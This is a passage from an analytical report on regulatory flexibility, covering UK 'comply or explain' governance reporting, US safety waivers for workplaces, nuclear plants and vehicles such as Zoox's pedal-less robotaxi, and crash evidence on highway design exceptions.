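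In *Corporate Governance in the UK* (2005), Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno examined 245 large non-financial companies from the end of 1998 to the middle of 2004. They read annual reports to see how each company dealt with eight provisions of an earlier version of the code, such as having separate people as chair and chief executive, appointing a senior independent director, and limiting directors' notice periods to a year. This gave them 10,288 observations, each covering one company's handling of one provision in one year. Companies complied in 8,712 of them, about 85%.

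Compliance rose from 77% at the start of the period to 91% at the end, but the explanations for departures were much less impressive. In 17% of departures, the company gave no explanation, although the code required one. The researchers counted an explanation as specific if it contained details about the company's circumstances that someone could check, and as general otherwise. By their rough summary, about 90 of every 100 observations were cases of compliance. Of the other ten, two had no explanation, six had a general one and two had a specific one.

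In 1998 the engineering company BBA gave a specific explanation for not having appointed a senior independent director. Three non-executive directors had joined within the past year, and it wanted the board to settle first. An outsider can check those appointments and ask the following year whether the board has settled. Other companies gave explanations that almost any company could have used. Reuters said in 1999 that it considered such an appointment unnecessary at present, and Rentokil Initial said in 1998 that its directors' long contracts were in the company's best interests.

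The researchers did not judge whether the reasons made business sense, so some of the departures they counted as having specific explanations may not have been justified. They also found that a few explanations were inaccurate. Classifying the explanations involved some subjective judgement, but this would not affect the 17% of departures that had no explanation. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010), a later journal version of the study, again reported that companies frequently used standard explanations.

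The study also offers a way to decide where flexibility is worth keeping. For each provision, the researchers divided the number of specific explanations by the number of unexplained departures. A high ratio suggests that companies are departing from the provision because their circumstances differ, rather than ignoring it. The ratio was high for the provision on the senior independent director, but low for those on the proportion of non-executive directors and how many of them should be independent. At least 95% of companies already followed those two rules, and the researchers suggested that little would be lost by making them compulsory.

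### Recent reviews

According to Hinks (2015), in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*, the FRC found that by 2014, 94% of companies complied with every provision or all but one or two. Its chairman, Sir Win Bischoff, argued that "comply or explain" had allowed more demanding standards than hard rules would. He also announced that the FRC would begin to scrutinise companies' explanations.

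The FRC now reviews a sample of annual reports each year. The figures for 2022 to 2025 come from its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025). The figure for 2026 comes from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary of the latest review, *Corporate Reporting* (2026).

| Year of review | Companies that declared at least one departure |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
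| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

Part of the earlier fall may have come from a provision on executive pensions. Many companies used to explain a departure from it, but only three did so in the 2025 review. The rise in 2026 is harder to explain. The 2026 review was the first under a new version of the code. Each of the last two reviews also covered 100 companies, so chance could explain much of the change. Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that the FRC considers 39% broadly consistent with a long-term pattern of about one third, but this is hard to reconcile with the figures for 2022 and 2023.

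Companies have become good at declaring which provisions they depart from, and almost all of those in the 2026 review did so clearly. The FRC still thought that their explanations could improve, as it had two years earlier. FM magazine's *UK FRC* quotes a previous review that found unexplained departures and "boilerplate reporting". Some companies in that review gave a date by which they would comply but no reason for the departure.

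The 2025 review includes an example of an explanation the FRC considers weak. A company should have an outsider help review its board's performance at least every three years. One company said only that it had carried out an internal review with an anonymous questionnaire, which it considered sufficient. The FRC wanted to know when the last external review took place, why the company had not held another, and whether it planned one.

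The FRC's example of a better answer is much more informative. The board in that example had been due for an external review in 2021 but postponed it every year because so many directors had changed. It carried out internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the help of an outside survey, and promised to decide in 2025 what kind of review to hold next. A reader can tell from this that the external review is more than three years late and still has no date. If the agency in the water example wrote an equally clear report every year, the camp could remain at nine litres indefinitely.

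British regulators are extending the approach despite these weaknesses. Mondaq's *Corporate Law Update* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority had planned to make part of its new sustainability reporting regime mandatory but, after consultation, put the whole regime on a comply-or-explain basis.

### What investors did with the explanations

Comply or explain relies on shareholders to judge the explanations, but Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found little sign that they did. Most companies repeated the same explanation every year, then moved straight to full compliance. If shareholders were applying pressure, they seem to have been asking for compliance rather than better explanations.

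Share returns followed the same pattern. Companies that complied fully or gave specific explanations returned about 5% a year more than companies whose explanations were general or missing. Among companies of similar size and ratio of book value to market value, the difference exceeded 12% a year. Companies that gave specific reasons for not complying did about as well as companies that complied. The researchers argue that investors could have made money by reading the explanations, and that if many had, share prices would have adjusted and the difference would have shrunk.

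This does not mean that better explanations improve a company's performance, because well-run companies may simply produce better reports. The researchers also did not control for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, though they thought it likely mattered.

The supermarket chain Morrison shows what can happen when shareholders pay attention late. It departed from six of the eight provisions and had no non-executive directors, and it explained this poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company did well. In 2004 Morrison took over a rival, Safeway, and then issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history. Three more soon followed. Under pressure from shareholders, it appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four others by September. By July 2005 its shares had underperformed the main index of large British companies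 by nearly 40%. Better explanations might not have prevented any of this, but investors could see since at least 1998 that the board had no independent members.

Some investors may treat any departure as a failure. *From principles to prosperity*, an essay published by the Institute of Directors (IoD), a business association, argues that index funds own shares in thousands of companies and lack the staff to consider each one's reasons. A company that departs from any of the 41 provisions therefore risks criticism however good its explanation, and may decide it is easier to comply. The essay is the opinion of one person, a former supporter of comply or explain who had worked at a large investment firm. The rise in declared departures in 2026 suggests that many boards are still willing to take the risk.

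The FRC shares some of this concern. In 2024 it urged investors and proxy advisers, the firms that recommend how shareholders should vote, to support better explanations (FRC, 2024). In March 2026 it told them in guidance that a well-reasoned explanation for a departure "is not a governance failure" (FRC, 2026). Two decades earlier, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues had asked for ways to make shareholders give explanations more attention.

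### Shareholders and camp residents

Shareholders who dislike an explanation can sell their shares or vote against the directors. They also have a reason to read it, because they lose money if the company is badly run. In Morrison's case they acted late, but the board did change.

The residents of the camp usually have no comparable power. They cannot move to another water supplier or vote out the head of the agency, and they may be afraid to complain about an agency they depend on for water. Sphere's definition of accountability includes giving affected people the means to challenge an agency's decisions. An agency can set up a complaints desk for this, but the same agency then decides whether to change the ration.

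Donors have more power over the agency, but they do not drink the water. They also cannot easily punish a vague report, because withdrawing their money would probably leave the camp with even less water, at least until another agency takes over. A donor could instead pay an independent person to ask residents how many containers they filled that day and compare the answers with the agency's record.

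## The tests a waiver request must pass

Unlike Sphere, US regulators of workplaces, nuclear reactors and vehicles can refuse a waiver, and they may grant one only on grounds the law allows. Most of these grounds are versions of four tests.

| Test | What the applicant must prove | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Its alternative is at least as safe as compliance | Keeps safety at the level of the requirement |
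| Hardship | Compliance would cost it far more than is reasonable | Trades safety against money |
| Impossibility or conflict | It cannot comply in time, or complying would break another rule | Accepts a shortfall, often for a limited period |
| Public interest | The waiver would benefit people other than the applicant | Depends on which benefits the regulator counts |

Only the equivalence test protects safety by itself. Laws that use the other tests usually also limit the extra risk. The US government's rules for waiving safeguards on its own AI systems similarly balance safety against an agency's need to do its work.

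### Workplace variances

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 provides for two main kinds of variance. To get a permanent one, an employer must show that its workers will be as safe and healthy as they would be if it followed the standard. It must prove this by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means that the claim is more likely true than not, and it cannot use saving money as a ground for the request.

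The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has granted variances to tunnelling contractors whose crews work in compressed air. These workers must return to normal pressure slowly to avoid decompression sickness, and OSHA's standard prescribes decades-old timetables for doing so. The contractors wanted to use newer French timetables, in which workers breathe oxygen, and OSHA accepted that these were at least as protective. Equivalence is easiest to defend in cases like this one, where the rule has not been updated to reflect newer knowledge.

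An employer can apply for a temporary variance if it cannot meet a new standard by its starting date because specialists or equipment are unavailable, or because building work cannot be finished in time. The employer must take all available steps to protect its workers in the meantime and have a programme for complying as soon as practicable. The variance lasts a year at most, and OSHA can renew it twice. The Act does not list expense among the acceptable reasons, so the employer must show that it cannot comply in time, and hardship alone is not enough. Employers must tell workers about either kind of variance application, and workers can ask for a hearing.

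### Nuclear exemptions

A nuclear plant can apply for an exemption under a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.12. The exemption must be lawful, pose no undue risk to public health and safety, and be consistent with national defence and security. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will not consider it at all without at least one of six "special circumstances":

- Applying the rule would conflict with another NRC requirement.
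- Applying it in this case would not serve its underlying purpose, or is not necessary to achieve that purpose.
- Compliance would cost far more than the NRC expected when it adopted the rule, or far more than similar plants have paid.
- The exemption would bring a health or safety benefit that makes up for any loss of safety.
- The relief is temporary and the applicant has tried in good faith to comply.
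- Some other important circumstance, which the NRC did not consider when it wrote the rule, puts an exemption in the public interest.

A plant that proves hardship must still show "no undue risk". This condition is weaker than OSHA's "as safe as compliance", because it allows an exempted plant to be somewhat less safe than one that follows the rule. In 2007 the NRC let a reactor at Indian Point, north of New York City, protect certain cables with fire barriers that would last as little as 24 minutes, although the rule required an hour. The NRC judged this protection sufficient, without having to find it equal to an hour's, because there was so little to burn in those areas that the plant could still shut down safely in a fire.

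### Vehicle exemptions

In the United States, a manufacturer generally may not sell a vehicle that fails any applicable federal safety standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can grant temporary exemptions under the regulation Part 555. *Temporary Exemption From Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*, in the government's online copy of its regulations (eCFR), lists four grounds for an exemption.

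| Ground | What the applicant must show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | Compliance would cause substantial hardship, and it has tried in good faith to comply | Makers of no more than 10,000 vehicles a year; three years |
| New safety feature | The exemption would help to develop or test a feature at least as safe as the standard | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would help to develop or test the vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |
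| Overall equivalence | Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as a nonexempt one | 2,500 vehicles a year; two years |

NHTSA must also find that any exemption is consistent with the public interest and with the aims of the vehicle safety law. A hardship application therefore gets some safety review, even though the regulation sets no particular level of safety for it.

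The second and fourth grounds both require equivalence but measure it differently. Under the second, a new safety feature has to match the standard it replaces. Under the fourth, overall equivalence, NHTSA compares whole vehicles, and the manufacturer can count protection that no standard requires. Better airbags could in principle offset weaker headlights, which would leave pedestrians worse off because the airbags don't protect them.

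### A robotaxi without a brake pedal

Amazon-owned Zoox builds a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals and two passenger benches that face each other. The company originally stated that the vehicle complied with all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in June 2025, after discussions with the agency, Zoox asked for an exemption to demonstrate its vehicles. NHTSA granted it on 4 August 2025, on condition that Zoox remove or cover its statements of compliance.

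That exemption came from a separate programme for uses such as research and demonstrations. From 2016 to 2025, the programme covered more than 460 imported automated vehicles, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). NHTSA did not open it to American-built vehicles until April 2025, and announced Zoox's exemption as the first for such vehicles. Zoox also needed a Part 555 exemption to run a commercial service.

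Zoox applied on 22 August 2025, on the ground of overall equivalence, for a waiver from parts of eight standards: windscreen defrosting, windscreen wiping, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. The brake standard, for example, requires a pedal, which the company argued its vehicle didn't need because no human would drive it.

NHTSA's *Zoox, Inc.--Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2025) made the application public that September. The agency then asked Zoox further questions about the design, the driving software and the planned operations. It did not ask for public comments until March 2026, when it published *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026) in the Federal Register and allowed 30 days. Part 555 provides for no formal hearing. Because Zoox had claimed confidentiality for some of its material, the public had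 to judge the case for equivalence from redacted copies of the application, its appendices and Zoox's answers.

The notice drew 120 comments. R Street Institute (2026), a think tank, supported the petition, as did groups representing cyclists and disabled people. TTD (2026), a federation of transport unions, wanted NHTSA to reject the whole application because it believed Zoox had not shown equivalent safety. If NHTSA granted an exemption, TTD wanted the agency to require its approval before any change to the conditions in which the vehicles drive, and to bar Zoox from marketing the vehicles to public transport agencies.

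NHTSA granted the exemption for two years from 31 July 2026, a little over eleven months after Zoox applied. It did so because it found that compliance would prevent Zoox from selling or commercially deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one (NHTSA, 2026).

An applicant can meet the "would prevent" requirement even if it could have built a vehicle that complies. Zoox could presumably have built a robotaxi with a steering wheel and pedals that nobody used. Waymo, the market leader, runs its service with modified Jaguars, and TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes that Waymo's current fleet does not need the approval that Zoox did. NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* says that an applicant can satisfy this part of the test by stating that compliance would prevent the sale, describing how the vehicle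 departs from the standards and justifying its claim of equal safety. In practice, then, a request depends almost entirely on its evidence of equal safety.

### What the applicant has to send

An applicant claiming overall equivalence must describe every difference from a compliant vehicle and any extra safety equipment. It must also supply the results of any tests showing that the vehicle fails a standard or that it is safer overall. The regulation also allows "other arguments" for equivalence. NHTSA's guidance gives examples, such as an account of the company's engineering process or an independent assessment.

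For automated vehicles, the guidance suggests further information:

- how far the driving system has travelled, with and without a human supervisor, and any deaths or injuries
- the speeds, roads and weather in which the vehicle will operate, and what it does if conditions change
- backup braking systems, the hardest braking the software can command, and the shortest stopping distance from top speed
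- the training of remote staff and the number of vehicles each will support
- how emergency workers can deal with the vehicle and move it

The applicant must also explain why the exemption is in the public interest. NHTSA's list of possible benefits includes innovation, access to transport, the environment and effects on jobs. The guidance gives no weights for these, so an applicant cannot tell how NHTSA would weigh effects on jobs against better transport for blind passengers. An applicant who shows such benefits still needs the equivalence finding, as Zoox did.

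The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year limits how many people a mistaken finding could expose to harm. The regulation's wording covers vehicles "sold", which would have left out a company that keeps its robotaxis and sells only rides. NHTSA therefore interprets the cap to include vehicles that a company leases or operates commercially on public roads. Under this interpretation, Zoox can deploy up to 5,000 vehicles over the two years.

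### Conditions that can change

The law firm Baker Donelson's summary, *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, describes the main conditions on Zoox's exemption. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times. The robotaxi may not carry children under eight without an older companion or operate in adverse weather. Zoox must report events such as traffic citations and driving system disengagements each month, and incidents within set periods. NHTSA can order the whole fleet to stop if it identifies an imminent danger. Carscoops (2026), relaying a Reuters report, adds that the remote operators must be in the United States and that Zoox must publish a map of where its vehicles run.

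In the past, NHTSA rarely attached conditions to Part 555 exemptions, and those conditions stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. It concluded that fixed conditions did not suit driving software, which might begin on a few slow streets and later handle an entire city. Since June 2025 it has planned to put one permanent condition in the exemption, requiring the company to follow a separate "operational authorization". NHTSA can update that authorization by letter, so its first review can focus on what the vehicle can do now.

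This should make decisions faster and let NHTSA react to bad news without ending the exemption. It also means that NHTSA makes important choices after the public has commented. NHTSA plans to publish each new authorization, but its guidance provides no comment period before a change. A company could win approval for a small, slow service and later get permission by letter for a much larger one. The company does have to ask NHTSA before it exceeds its authorization, which at least partly meets TTD's request for advance approval of changes.

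Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026) objects to the approach for a different reason, arguing that rules which evolve with one company's technology may fit that company and keep out its competitors.

### Other applications and the changes of 2026

NHTSA has decided few of these cases. In February 2020 it exempted Nuro's low-speed delivery vehicle, which carries goods and no people, on the low-emission ground. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise sought an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one (Levin, *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides*). Insurance Journal (2026) reports that NHTSA spent years reviewing several petitions without acting on them. When a regulator never answers a petition, it has in effect refused it, but the applicant gets no reasons and has no decision to challenge.

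When NHTSA approved Zoox's application, it was also reviewing one from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle with no driver aboard. NHTSA's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, included two changes that could matter more than any single exemption.

An interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it, now lets the NHTSA administrator include vehicles in a Part 555 exemption even if they were built before it took effect. Exemptions used to cover only vehicles built on or after that date. The change avoids scrapping a usable fleet because of its date of manufacture, but it also makes it less risky for a company to build vehicles before applying for an exemption. Once hundreds of vehicles are finished, a refusal becomes much more expensive, and the applicant will certainly cite that expense. NHTSA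 extended the comment period by 30 days at the request of a carmakers' association.

NHTSA is also changing the standards themselves. It has proposed new versions of the standards on defrosting, wiping and brakes, and has announced plans to revise several more. Together, these revisions cover seven of the eight standards in Zoox's exemption, all except glazing. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary after the revisions. But it has granted very few exemptions so far, so it will have little experience of exempted vehicles to draw on when rewriting the standards.

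### Why equivalence is hard to show

A new technology has little operating history, and a short record in a few places can miss hazards that appear only occasionally. Before the exemption, Zoox had offered only free rides in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. It had also recently recalled its software over how the vehicles navigate heavy smoke.

The baseline is also open to dispute. Part 555 refers to "nonexempt vehicles", which could mean the average car on the road, a new car with the latest crash-avoidance equipment, or a robotaxi that has a steering wheel. The average car is the easiest to beat because it reflects old vehicles and drunk drivers. A robotaxi could be safer than that average and still be more dangerous than the sober taxi driver it replaces. Nor can a company fairly compare its record on slow city streets with a national average that includes rural highways.

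The applicant may also have to work out what a requirement is for. Wipers let a driver see through rain, so they seem pointless in a car without a driver. Other requirements have uses that regulators may never have written down. A steering wheel and pedals, for example, also let a police officer move a car that has stopped across a junction, which an engineer who considered only normal driving would miss. NHTSA helps to catch this omission by asking about moving the vehicle, and Zoox's file includes a guide for emergency crews and material for training them.

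### How many miles without a death?

Suppose ordinary cars have one fatal crash for every 100 million miles, which is close to the US average, and a company claims that its robotaxis have no more than that. How far would the robotaxis have to travel without a fatal crash to support the claim?

If the true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile and crashes occur independently, the chance of driving *N* miles without one is about *e*^(−*rN*). Statisticians commonly ask for 95% confidence. This means finding the distance at which a vehicle with the claimed rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Because *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, *rN* must equal 3. This gives the "rule of three":

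miles needed = 3 ÷ claimed rate

For a baseline of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the required distance is 300 million miles with no fatal crashes. If the right baseline is twice as safe, at one fatal crash per 200 million miles, the required distance is 600 million miles. A single fatal crash raises the first figure to about 475 million.

Zoox could hardly have driven that far in a limited service, and even its full quota of vehicles would struggle to do so in two years. If it added 2,500 robotaxis a year at a steady pace and each drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would average 1,250 vehicles in the first year and 3,750 in the second. It would travel about 250 million miles before the exemption expired, which is too few to finish the test.

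Safe vehicles can also fail the test. A robotaxi exactly as safe as the baseline has only a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without a fatal crash. One twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. A regulator that required this proof before any deployment would reject many vehicles that would have saved lives, and most developers could not afford to attempt it.

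Part 555 doesn't set a level of confidence. At 50% confidence, which is roughly how some people interpret "more likely than not", the distance falls to 69 million miles. But a vehicle that only matched the baseline would then pass half the time, and some worse vehicles would pass too.

Another approach is to count events that happen more often. If ordinary cars had one injury crash every two million miles, six million miles without one would be enough to support a claim about injuries. It would not be enough to support a claim about deaths, because a robotaxi might avoid many minor collisions and still handle a rare, severe one badly. The software also changes, and if the company installs a new version after 100 million miles, someone has to decide whether the old miles still count as evidence.

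NHTSA's finding on Zoox must therefore rest largely on engineering evidence and the conditions it set, since nobody had driven enough miles to prove equivalence from deaths alone. This is reasonable for a new technology with a small fleet, but the evidence is weaker than readers might expect from the word "equivalent". The monthly reports will be more useful if NHTSA uses them to check its original finding.

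### Compensating measures

A compensating measure can help prove equivalence. A robotaxi whose sensors work poorly in heavy rain is less safe than an ordinary car in those conditions, but it may be as safe overall if it never drives in them. NHTSA says it may impose conditions partly to ensure that an exemption satisfies its legal basis.

The reviewer must check that the measure addresses the hazard the departure creates. The reviewer can do this by writing out how someone could get hurt. Without wipers, for example, water might cover a camera, the software might fail to detect a pedestrian, and the car might hit her. Each proposed measure should interrupt that sequence.

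| Proposed measure | Does it address the hazard? | What the reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| A device that cleans the camera | Yes, it restores the car's view | Tests in rain, mud and freezing weather |
| A ban on driving in heavy rain | Yes, if the car stops in time | What happens when a storm begins in the middle of a trip |
| A remote assistant | Only if the car or the assistant notices the problem | How long help takes to arrive, and whether it works when the phone network fails |
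| Better airbags | No, they protect passengers and not the pedestrian | Whether the applicant has counted them against the wrong hazard |
| Monthly reports to the regulator | No, they only help someone find the problem later | Who reads them and what would make that person act |

The reviewer should also look for a common cause that could disable both the original protection and its replacement. If heavy rain blinds the main camera and the backup camera together, the backup adds little. The reviewer should then check how large the replacement's effect is, because a measure can address the right hazard and still be too weak. Road engineers can sometimes estimate the effect from crash records, but a manufacturer of a new kind of vehicle will usually need tests designed for the purpose.

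Restrictions on use are often easier to verify than new equipment. A regulator can, for example, compare a robotaxi's trip log with weather records. But these are also the restrictions companies most want to relax, because a taxi service that closes whenever it rains will lose customers. When Zoox asks to operate in worse weather, NHTSA should treat this as a request to remove a compensating measure and ask for evidence that something else now provides the same protection.

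### Does hardship reward delay?

Suppose two small carmakers have three years to meet a new crash standard, and the redesign will cost each of them $3 million. One saves up and finishes on time, while the other spends its money on advertising. At the deadline, the second company can truthfully say that finding $3 million within the year would ruin it. If NHTSA grants it a hardship exemption, it can keep selling the old model, even though its competitor has already paid for the redesign.

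An applicant must usually show that it tried in good faith to comply. Part 555 requires the applicant to provide a chronology of its efforts, related to the history of the standard, and to describe the alternatives it rejected. The applicant must also supply three years of financial accounts, estimate the cost of complying immediately and after each year of the exemption, and give a date by which it will comply or stop making the vehicle. Lying in an application is a crime. A carmaker that spent its money on advertising instead should fail this test because it would have almost nothing to put in the chronology.

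This works against a company that did nothing, but less well against one that did a little each year, kept good records and always found a reason to postpone the expensive part. NHTSA would have to judge how hard the company could have tried, mainly from the company's own records. Refusing the waiver may also put the company's workers out of a job, though they had no say in the delay.

The workplace law avoids much of the problem because expense is not grounds for a temporary variance. The nuclear rule guards against it more subtly, by letting an applicant claim hardship if its costs would be well above those of similar plants. A plant that merely waited would normally face the same costs as the others, so it would have no special hardship to claim unless the delay itself had made the work more expensive.

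Part 555 instead limits hardship exemptions to small manufacturers and to three years at a time. But the time limit applies only to production, so a car built in the last month of an exemption may still be on the road fifteen years later, with a label on the window listing the standards it does not meet.

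## Highway design exceptions: the procedure and the crash record

NHTSA had little driving experience to rely on when it judged Zoox's robotaxi. Highway engineers have much more evidence, because a road stays in use for decades and police record the crashes on it. In Kentucky, Indiana and Utah, researchers have examined the crash records of roads built with design exceptions.

### Which shortfalls need an exception

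American road designers work largely from the "Green Book", a guide from the national association of state highway officials. FHWA's *The 13 Controlling Criteria* explains that the guide covers too many dimensions for a formal exception process to be practical for all of them. FHWA therefore chose 13 controlling criteria in 1985 for their importance to safety and traffic flow, and on 5 May 2016 it cut the list to ten.

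| Controlling criterion since 2016 | What it governs |
|---|---|
| Design speed | The speed for which engineers design the road's other features |
| Lane width | Room for each line of traffic |
| Shoulder width | Room beside the lanes to recover or stop |
| Horizontal curve radius | How sharp a bend may be |
| Superelevation rate | How steeply a bend is banked |
| Maximum grade | How steep a hill may be |
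| Stopping sight distance | How far ahead a driver can see in order to stop |
| Cross slope | The sideways tilt that drains water |
| Vertical clearance | Headroom under bridges |
| Design loading structural capacity | The weight a bridge must carry |

The three criteria that FHWA dropped were bridge width, vertical alignment (the shape of crests and dips) and the clearance between traffic and roadside objects. FHWA's *Revision of Thirteen Controlling Criteria for Design and Documentation of Design Exceptions* (2016) cites public comments, the agency's own experience and a 2014 review from the National Academies, NCHRP's *Evaluation of the 13 Controlling Criteria for Geometric Design*. That review ranked the criteria by their effects on safety and traffic for each type of road. Alabama's transportation department explains that research had found "little or no safety sensitivity" for some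 elements that engineers used to think crucial, and that the revision greatly reduced the use of the criteria on low-speed roads.

A designer who departs from one of the dropped criteria no longer needs a federal exception. FHWA encourages states to document such decisions but lets them choose how thoroughly. Georgia has kept some control by including clearance from roadside objects in its own standard criteria. The state transportation department's *DE/DV Guide* (GDOT, 2024) requires a "design variance" from the chief engineer for a departure from a state criterion.

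### One exception from the drawing to the file

Suppose a state is rebuilding two miles of rural highway on the main national network. The design manual specifies 12-foot lanes and 8-foot shoulders, but the road runs between a river and a row of houses. The designer proposes 11-foot lanes and 6-foot shoulders, so each needs an exception. The federal procedure applies even if the state pays for the whole project.

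The designer first has to rule out alternatives, such as buying nearby houses, building a wall along a river, or narrowing the road only where the houses stand. Agent, Pigman and Stamatiadis (2002), in *Safety Implications from Design Exceptions*, reviewed the files of 312 Kentucky projects from 1993 to 2000 and found that designers gave existing conditions as a reason in 66% of them. Typically, a county was replacing an old bridge on a winding road and wanted the new one to suit the bends on either side. Designers cited the land the project would need in a third of the requests and cost in a quarter. In Wolfe County, they wanted a narrower shoulder partly to discourage truck drivers from parking on it.

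The next step is the risk assessment, which was weak in the Kentucky requests. Only 21 referred directly to past crashes, and most of those gave no figures. TxDOT's *Design Exceptions*, part of the Texas manual, recommends summarizing and analyzing the site's crash history. More specifically, the *Design Exception Refresher* (2023) from Indiana's transportation department (INDOT) tells designers to count all crashes at the site, not just those they think the design element caused, but to leave out collisions with animals. They then compare the site with similar roads in the state. Crash history describes the old road, so if the project will change the design, INDOT's *RoadHAT Practice Pointers for Design Exceptions* (2018) directs designers to equations that predict crashes on the new one.

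As mitigation, the designer in our example adds rumble strips, which are grooves that make a noise and shake the car when a driver drifts out of the lane. The request then goes to the state's chief engineer, and also to FHWA if the federal agency takes a direct interest in the project. Hunter, Rodgers and colleagues (2017), in *Design Exception In-Service Monitoring Program Development*, note that state manuals did not make clear whether a designer could appeal a refusal.

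Once the request is on file and the road is built, FHWA's process calls for the agency to monitor how the road performs. When Hunter and colleagues wrote, no state had a programme for doing this.

### Nominal and substantive safety

Highway engineers distinguish nominal safety from substantive safety. A road is nominally safe if its dimensions meet the design criteria. Its substantive safety is its actual or expected crash record, including the severity of the crashes. A shoulder one inch too narrow makes a road nominally unsafe but hardly affects the number of crashes. A road that meets every criterion can still have a bad crash record, because the criteria rest on simplified models and local conditions vary.

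A design exception accepts a nominal shortfall, so the reviewer has to judge the substantive effect. Engineers often estimate it with crash modification factors, which are multipliers from earlier research. A factor of 1.10 means 10% more crashes, and 0.85 means 15% fewer. The following figures are only illustrative. Suppose the full-width road would have four crashes a year, and the factors are 1.05 for the narrower lanes, 1.10 for the narrower shoulders and 0.85 for the rumble strips:

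4 × 1.05 × 1.10 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9 crashes a year

Without the strips, the estimate would be 4.6 crashes a year, so they appear to offset all of the added risk, but only narrowly. They have to prevent a little over 13% of crashes to do so, and if their true factor is 0.95, the road will have about 4.4 crashes a year.

The multiplication assumes that each change has the same proportional effect whatever else the designer does. That is doubtful here because rumble strips and shoulders both help drivers who are running off the road, and a driver woken by the strips has two feet less in which to recover. The strips may therefore prevent fewer crashes on this road than on the roads where researchers measured their effect. The calculation also assumes that the factors apply to this type of road and to all its crashes. It doesn't account for severity, so it could show an improvement on a road that has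 fewer crashes but more deaths.

The exception's estimated effect on safety also depends on the baseline. The agency could put rumble strips on the full-width road too, which would reduce its total to 3.4 crashes a year. Compared with that design, the exception would add about one crash every two years. *Safety Impacts of Design Exceptions in Utah* (Porter and Wood, 2012) quotes a 1997 federal policy guide that opposes any exception that would result in "degrading the relative safety of the roadway". That wording does not specify whether to compare the new design with the old road, the full-width road, or the full-width road with strips.

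### Crash records in three states

Agent and colleagues visited 86 of the Kentucky sites and could analyse crashes at 65. They compared crash rates before and after construction where the dates allowed, and used the state average for similar roads as the comparison where they didn't. Only six sites had a higher rate than the one used for comparison, and the researchers concluded there was no evidence of harm.

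This is encouraging but weak evidence. Work at some of the 65 sites was unfinished, so their crash histories could not reflect the new design. The study also lacked crash data for roads outside the state system, where many of the bridge replacements took place. Every project also improved the layout of the old road. A new bridge with a slightly tight bend may well be safer than the decayed one it replaced, but that doesn't show how safe a bridge built without the exception would have been.

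*Safety Impacts of Design Exceptions* (Malyshkina, Mannering and Thomaz, 2009) compared 36 sites in Indiana that had exceptions with 71 similar sites that did not. The state had approved the exceptions between 1998 and 2003, and the crash records ran from 2003 to 2007. Using models that accounted for other differences between the roads, the study found no statistically significant adverse effect on the number or severity of crashes.

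Malyshkina and Mannering published a larger version of the study in 2010, with 48 exception sites, most of them bridges, and 98 sites without exceptions. They again found no significant effect on crash frequency or severity. But a further test suggested that the causes of crashes worked differently at the exception sites, and they wanted more data to explore why. They warned that their sample was too small to support general conclusions about policy.

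The Utah study is the most informative, because Porter and Wood published their estimates in full. They started with 63 projects that the state had built with exceptions and excluded those on bridges, intersections and interchanges, which left 48. Half of these had an exception for shoulder width. Porter and Wood compared the 48 projects with 132 stretches of road that had similar traffic, lanes and surroundings, some of them within the same projects.

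The researchers used propensity scores to check how well the comparison stretches of road matched those with exceptions. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a stretch would have an exception, given its recorded features. If the two groups have similar scores, they are probably alike in those features, though they may differ in unrecorded ones. The first 91 comparison stretches did not match well enough, so the researchers added more. The final match was good except on freeways, because Utah had no more urban freeway stretches to add.

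From 2006 to 2008, almost 35,000 crashes took place on the 180 stretches of road. After adjusting for traffic and layout, Porter and Wood estimated that roads with exceptions had about 1% more crashes than those without, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% fewer to 25% more. For crashes that killed or injured someone, they estimated 1% fewer, with an interval from 22% fewer to 25% more.

Porter and Wood say the two groups have "the same" expected crash frequency, which is too strong. Their interval includes a 15.5% increase, which is how much the narrower lanes and shoulders in our example would raise crashes without rumble strips. The study could therefore have missed an effect of the size that designers worry about.

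The overall figure also combines freeways with other roads, where the results differed. On freeways, stretches with exceptions had about 39% more crashes, with an interval from 4% to 85% more. On other roads they had about 24% fewer, but the interval runs from 52% fewer to 18% more. On those other roads, the ratio of fatal crashes to crashes that only damaged property was also about twice as high on stretches with exceptions.

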